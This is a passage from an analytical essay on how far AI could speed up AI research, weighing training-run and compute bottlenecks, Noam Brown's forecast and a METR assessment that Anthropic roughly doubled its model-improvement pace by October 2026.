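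Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a company needs nine months to develop a model, including a three-month training run that nobody can shorten. By Amdahl's law, even an unlimited number of researchers could make the company at most three times as fast. To become 100 times as fast, it would have to develop the model in less than three days, including the training run.

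Companies can avoid the wait for a new model by continuing to improve an existing one, and they can shorten a training run with more efficient methods. So far, though, developers have had good reasons to use those efficiency gains to train bigger models rather than to finish runs sooner.

Experiments also need chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of the research effort at an AI company comes from computing and one-third from people. If both inputs combine in the standard way, a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips produce only 100^(1/3), or 4.6, times as much research, even if they never duplicate each other's work. Accounting for computing in this way cuts r to a third of its estimated value, below 1 in all three areas they studied. A different formula, in which labour replaces computing less easily, puts a firm limit on how much adding researchers can speed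 up research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs raises the pace only about 30 times. It is still unclear which formula fits AI research, and Ho and Whitfill want companies to find out by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

Brown's own forecast is fairly modest, with a very wide range. He told Patel that making AI research three times as fast would already be enormous, given how fast it moves now. He doesn't rule out a 50% or tenfold increase, but he doesn't expect a hundredfold acceleration overnight. Patel asked how much slower OpenAI would be with a hundredth of its computing power if the smartest people in the world worked there. Brown said it would be noticeably slower, but not 100 times slower.

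### A doubling at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the public its first detailed outside look at how much AI speeds up research inside a leading company. The evaluator's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. The newsletter thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A doubling is already within the range Brown thought possible.

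The estimate rests mainly on an index of test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow.

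METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it is hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He defended the redactions partly on the grounds that the details could help others go faster.

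A doubling in about a year is a large effect, and it is evidence against the view that AI would make little difference to research. But it can hardly be used to estimate what a larger team of agents adds, because METR compared two periods between which Anthropic's models improved and its use of agents changed. Most of the speed-up also came from AI assisting people rather than from agents doing research on their own. To isolate the effect of team size, Anthropic would have to give similar research groups the same model and different numbers of agents.

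Even if the whole doubling had come from extra research labour, we would need to know how much labour was added to calculate λ. If effective labour grew 1.6 times, λ is 1.4, as Chan and colleagues assume. If it grew fourfold, λ is 0.5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that would put λ at 0.28. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If the true figure were 3, λ would be 0.63.
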